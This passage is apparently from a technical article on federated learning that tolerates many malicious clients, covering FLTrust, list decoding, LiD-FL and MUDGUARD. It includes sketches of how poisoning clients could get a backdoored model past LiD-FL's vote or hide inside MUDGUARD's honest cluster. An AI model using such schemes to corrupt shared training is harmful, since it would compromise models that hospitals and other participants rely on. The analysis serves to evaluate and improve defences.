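| OpenCLAW-Nexus | 5,000 public images | 20% |

The server can often collect a hundred examples. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset. *Zeno++* suggests getting the data from a trusted third party, or from a few trusted clients that upload some of their data with added noise. The second option gives up part of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect, and the server first has to know which clients to trust.

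The server's data may also be unrepresentative. If 1% of patients have sickle cell disease, a random sample of 100 patients has a 37% chance of including none with the disease. The sickle cell hospital's update may then get a low score, just as a median would discount it. The operator can deliberately add examples from such groups to the server's data, but it can't add them to the data held by a majority of clients. It can only do this for groups it knows exist.

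Poisoning the trusted data does more harm than poisoning a client. If someone corrupts the root dataset in the three-client example so that the server's update becomes (−1, 0), the attacking client gets a trust score of 1 and both honest clients get zero. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand this, but reply that a company can check a small dataset by hand. Such checks are a reasonable defence against outside attackers, but less so against a dishonest employee or labelling instructions that everyone has misunderstood.

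FLTrust's results suggest that a server still needs its clients even when its trusted data are good enough to judge them. A server that trained only on its 100 trusted digits had an error rate of 0.21, compared with 0.05 when it used them to judge clients' updates. Recognising a bad update direction takes fewer examples than learning the whole task, and a set too small for training may even be enough to choose between a few finished models.

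But with only a small set of trusted data, the server can detect only fairly large faults. When a model is 80% accurate, a test on 100 examples measures its accuracy with a standard error of four percentage points. Comparing two models on the same examples is more precise, but an attacker who lowers the model's accuracy by half a percentage point per round could still go unnoticed. The server needs more trusted data to detect smaller faults, but the more it has, the less it gains from its clients. This is much less of a problem for Gauntlet, because its contributors supply computing power rather than data.

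## Keeping several models instead of one

The two-worlds argument rules out a guarantee only if the server must give a single answer. If the server can return both candidate values, one of them is right, but someone still has to choose between them later, perhaps with better evidence than the server has.

### A short list with one good answer

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) analyzes the limits of this idea. In its setting, a share $\gamma$ of the data comes from the distribution of interest and the rest can be anything. A problem is *list-decodable* with list size $m$ and error $\epsilon$ if an efficient algorithm can output at most $m$ answers, at least one of which is within $\epsilon$ of the right one. The term comes from error-correcting codes.

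The list needs about $1/\gamma$ entries. If two of ten clients are honest, the other eight can form four false pairs that agree as closely as the honest pair. All five pairs are then equally plausible to the server, so a list of four answers may leave out the honest one. The list doesn't need many more than five entries, because each plausible answer needs the support of a fifth of the clients, and only five groups of that size fit without overlapping.

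Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of this length is enough when the losses are strongly convex. For estimating a mean, the best entry's error is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\gamma)}{\gamma}},$$

leaving out a constant, where $\sigma$ bounds the standard deviation of the good data in any one direction. With $\gamma = 0.2$ this is about $3.4\sigma$, whatever the number of parameters. A single honest data point in a million dimensions may be $1{,}000\sigma$ from the mean, so the list is far better than a few points picked at random.

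The proof works because bad data either resemble the good data and do little harm, or differ from them and can be separated. The algorithm gives every data point its own estimate and confines these estimates to a small ellipse. It removes points that stretch the ellipse too much, groups the remaining estimates into clusters and repeats the procedure within each cluster.

For a mean in $d$ dimensions, the guarantee requires at least $d/\gamma$ data points. If each client's update counts as one point and 20% of clients are honest, a model with a million parameters would need five million clients, so the theorem doesn't cover twelve hospitals training a neural network.

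### Choosing from the list with trusted data

Charikar and colleagues also define *semi-verified learning*, in which the learner has a few verified data points in addition to the untrusted ones. The learner can use the verified points to select an answer from the list. The chance that a particular bad answer beats the good one by luck falls exponentially with the number of verified points. A longer list has more bad answers that could win by luck, but the number of points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Keeping the risk below 1% takes about twice as many points for a list of 200 answers as for a list of two.

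For some simple models, a single verified point can be enough because the untrusted data have narrowed down the answer. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) also gives guarantees for rules that classify items by whether they lie above or below a threshold, even when most crowd workers are adversarial.

The final answer can't be better than the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough lists, so even the best entry, selected using trusted data, had a large error. It describes the best achievable error in the semi-verified setting as an open question.

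### LiD-FL step by step

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, applied list decoding to federated learning. The server has no data and keeps a list of $q$ models throughout training. In each round:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns the update.
3. The server adds the updated model to the list, which now has $q+1$ models. It keeps the old version too, so a bad update doesn't overwrite a good model.
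4. The server sends all $q+1$ models to every client. Each honest client votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data. Byzantine clients vote as they like.
5. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

Suppose four of ten clients are honest and $q = 2$, so the clients vote on three models. If all four honest clients vote for model A, it has at least four votes. For A to come last, the other two models would need at least four votes each, or eight in total. The attackers have only six votes, so A stays on the list.

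In general, a model with $\gamma n$ honest votes can come last only if all $q+1$ models have at least that many. This would take at least $(q+1)\gamma n$ votes, and the clients have only $n$. The model therefore cannot come last if $q+1 > 1/\gamma$, that is, if $q$ is at least $\lfloor 1/\gamma\rfloor$. The server needs to know a lower bound on $\gamma$ to choose $q$.

The best model improves for certain only when the server picks both that model and an honest client, which happens with probability $\gamma/q$:

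| Honest clients | Shortest safe list | Chance of picking the best model and an honest client |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 60% |
| 40% | 2 | 20% |
| 20% | 5 | 4% |
| 10% | 10 | 1% |

Training therefore slows down roughly with the square of $1/\gamma$. It also requires a lot of communication, because every client downloads every model in every round, although only one client trains. Liu and colleagues tried collecting updates from all clients and averaging groups of similar updates, which improved accuracy in most of their tests.

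### What the convergence theorem assumes

The convergence theorem assumes that clients draw their data from the same distribution, hold equal amounts of it and take one gradient step per round. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, with curvature between $\mu$ and $L$, and the gradient noise must have variance at most $\sigma^2$. Each client must also be able to measure a model's loss to within $\eta$ with probability at least $p$.

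Let $f(w_t)$ be the loss of the best model on the list after $t$ rounds and $f^\star$ the lowest possible loss. Leaving out factors close to 1, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}[f(w_T)-f^\star] \;\le\; e^{-\mu\gamma T/(Lq)}\,\mathbb{E}[f(w_0)-f^\star] \;+\; \frac{q\,(4\eta L+\sigma^2)}{2\mu\gamma}.$$

The first term shrinks with training but the second doesn't. With the shortest safe list, the second term is 20 times larger when 10% of the clients are honest than when 40% are.

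This guarantee also requires enough clients to make the votes reliable. The published condition requires 85 clients when 40% are honest, $q=2$, loss measurements are accurate 99% of the time, and the risk of a failed vote is 1 in 10,000 per round. But the proof omits a square in its last step, and Hoeffding's inequality, which it uses, gives about 610 clients. The error doesn't affect the counting argument for honest clients who all vote the same way.

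### Experiments beyond one half

Liu and colleagues compared LiD-FL with plain averaging, two medians and averaging of clipped updates by training models with 35 clients whose data came from the same source. The table gives a neural network's percentage accuracy under whichever of six attacks lowered it most.

| Task | Byzantine clients | LiD-FL | Best other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 40% | 74 | 5 |
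| Handwritten characters | 60% | 71 | 1 |
| Handwritten characters | 80% | 58 | 1 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 60% | 50 | 9 |

When 60% of the clients sent random noise, averaging clipped updates did better than LiD-FL, reaching 78% on the characters compared with 71%. With 80% Byzantine clients, LiD-FL reached 58% with a standard deviation of 26 points over five runs, so some runs must have gone badly. The published figures for plain averaging and both medians are the same with 80% Byzantine clients as with 60%, which suggests a copying error.

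The attackers also voted dishonestly, choosing the model with the highest loss in the main tests. When they instead spread their votes at random over all models except the best, the worst result with 60% Byzantine clients fell from 71% to 60%. The attackers did not coordinate their votes to remove a particular model under either strategy.

The reported accuracy is for the best model on the final list. The experimenters could identify that model because they had every client's test data. A real server would have to rely on the clients' reports, most of which could be false.

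### When honest votes split

The counting argument fails if honest clients prefer different models. Suppose the four honest clients are two city hospitals and two rural ones. The list contains model A, which the city hospitals prefer, and a useless model C. An attacker submits model D, which works well on rural patients but contains a backdoor. The city hospitals vote for A and the rural ones for D. If three attackers vote for D and three for C, A gets two votes, C three and D five. The server drops A and keeps two models that attackers control.

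An attacker can also exploit the vote when all honest clients have similar data. The attacker trains a model properly but adds a backdoor, which need not increase the loss on ordinary examples. If the new model has a lower loss than A, all four honest clients vote for it. The list then contains a model with low loss, as the theorem guarantees, but that model has a backdoor. None of the six attacks in the experiments was a backdoor.

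A longer list of models protects smaller groups of voters. To protect a model that only two of ten clients support, the server needs to keep five models instead of two. Among twelve hospitals, the sickle cell hospital can protect its preferred model on its own if the list has twelve entries. In each round, the server then has a 1 in 144 chance of picking both this model and this hospital. Liu and colleagues leave the case of clients with different data to future work.

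### MUDGUARD gives each cluster its own model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MUDGUARD*, replace the vote with clustering. In each round, the system works as follows:

1. It computes the similarity between every two clients' updates. The measure is the cosine similarity after subtracting each update's own average value.
2. It compares two clients by their lists of similarities to all clients. If the distance between these lists is at most 1, the clients count as neighbours.
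3. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, joins neighbours into clusters. It doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
4. The system combines the updates within each cluster and returns the result only to that cluster's members.

Suppose four honest clients have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, six attackers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the similarity between the two groups is zero. The similarity lists of two honest clients are 0.71 apart, while those of an honest client and an attacker are 2.6 apart. The system therefore puts the two groups in separate clusters and trains a model for each. It doesn't matter that the attackers' cluster is larger, because the system doesn't have to decide which cluster is honest.

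MUDGUARD also hides individual updates from the servers. It uses at least three servers, fewer than half of which may be malicious. Each client adds noise to its update to protect its privacy, reduces the result to plus and minus signs, and splits these into *secret shares*, pieces that reveal nothing on their own. The servers compute the similarities from these shares, and clients can check the combined result with a special kind of hash. For the image model ResNet-18, the servers' cryptographic work takes about 24 seconds and 5.2 gigabytes of communication per round.

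Wang and colleagues tested the system with 100 clients whose data differed moderately. The percentages in the table are for handwritten digits, and "honest only" means plain averaging among the honest clients. In the edge-case attack, the attackers mislabel unusual but genuine inputs, such as 7s handwritten in an old Swedish style.

| Malicious clients | Accuracy, honest only | Accuracy, flipped labels | Accuracy, attack designed for the trimmed mean | Backdoor success | Edge-case success |
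|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.5 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 96.9 | 96.8 | 93.7 | 0.2 | 9.3 |

When 60% of clients flipped labels on the digits, MUDGUARD's clustering had true positive and true negative rates of about 92% to 93%. FLAME, an earlier method that treats small clusters as malicious, had rates of 61% and 65%. Most of MUDGUARD's mistakes occurred early in training, when honest and malicious updates were still similar.

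### Honest clients in separate clusters

MUDGUARD can also separate honest clients from each other. If two clients' updates have no similarity to each other or to anyone else's, their lists are $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart, beyond the limit of 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an honest client may be left out of every cluster.

Keeping several models may be better for the sickle cell hospital than exclusion by a median, because the hospital doesn't have to accept a model that ignores its patients. But it would probably have to train alone and gain nothing from the other hospitals' data. Larger groups also lose accuracy when they split. If 40 honest clients form ten clusters of four, the random error in each cluster's average is about three times as large as in the average of all 40.

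In the digit tests, accuracy fell to about 69% when clients' data differed most. Honest clients reached 71% by themselves, so the clustering did little additional harm. However, those tests divided the clients into ten groups with similar data, so most honest clients had others to join.

### Attackers who join the honest cluster

An attacker can join the honest cluster by sending an update that resembles the honest ones. Suppose four of ten clients are honest, and any two honest updates have the same sign in 80% of coordinates, which gives a similarity of 0.6. The six attackers train normally but all send the wrong sign in the same 5% of coordinates. Their updates have a similarity of about 0.53 to the honest ones and 0.62 to each other. The similarity lists of an attacker and an honest client are about 0.7 apart, so all ten end up in one cluster.

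Within a cluster, MUDGUARD moves each parameter in the direction that most members' signs indicate. The six attackers therefore determine the direction of every parameter they chose. Clustering removes the need for an honest majority among all clients, but each honest cluster still needs an honest majority among its own members.

Wang and colleagues tested a related attack, in which malicious clients balance a backdoor against similarity to honest updates. The backdoor had almost no effect on honest clients. Attackers that tried harder to look honest joined the honest clients' cluster more often, but their updates were then too weak to work. This is good evidence that clustering resists that attack, but Wang and colleagues didn't test a small bias shared by all attackers.

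MUDGUARD also leaves out attackers that behave honestly during training, on the grounds that such clients only improve the model. That is true while they behave, but a client could contribute honestly for 100 rounds and then attack, and MUDGUARD has no reputation system to record the change. It also assumes that all malicious clients use the same kind of attack throughout training.

### Who chooses the model

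With LiD-FL, each client tests the models on the final list and uses the one it considers acceptable. This suits a hospital, because its test data come from the patients it will treat. The choice depends on those data, which may not reveal a backdoor. MUDGUARD uses the similarity between updates to determine which model each client receives, and nobody compares the finished models. A client could still test its model and reject it.

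A keyboard company may need one default model for new phones that have no data yet. If LiD-FL ends with one good model and one bad one, and the company lets ten clients vote between them, six attackers can outvote four honest clients and select the bad model. This can happen even though the earlier votes guaranteed that the good model stayed on the list. With MUDGUARD, the company could pick the model from the largest cluster, but it would again be assuming an honest majority.

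The company can use trusted examples to choose between two models if their accuracies differ enough. If one model is 71% accurate and the other is almost always wrong, five examples are nearly always enough, because the good model would get all five wrong only 0.2% of the time. A difference of one percentage point is much harder to detect. If 20% of examples are ones that only one model gets right, the company needs about 8,000 examples to make the difference twice its standard error.

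FLTrust uses its trusted examples in every round, while a company with a finished list of models needs them only once. But if one model works better for most patients and another works better for those with sickle cell disease, trusted examples can't determine which to release. The operator has to decide which patients to prioritize, or release both models and let each hospital pick one.
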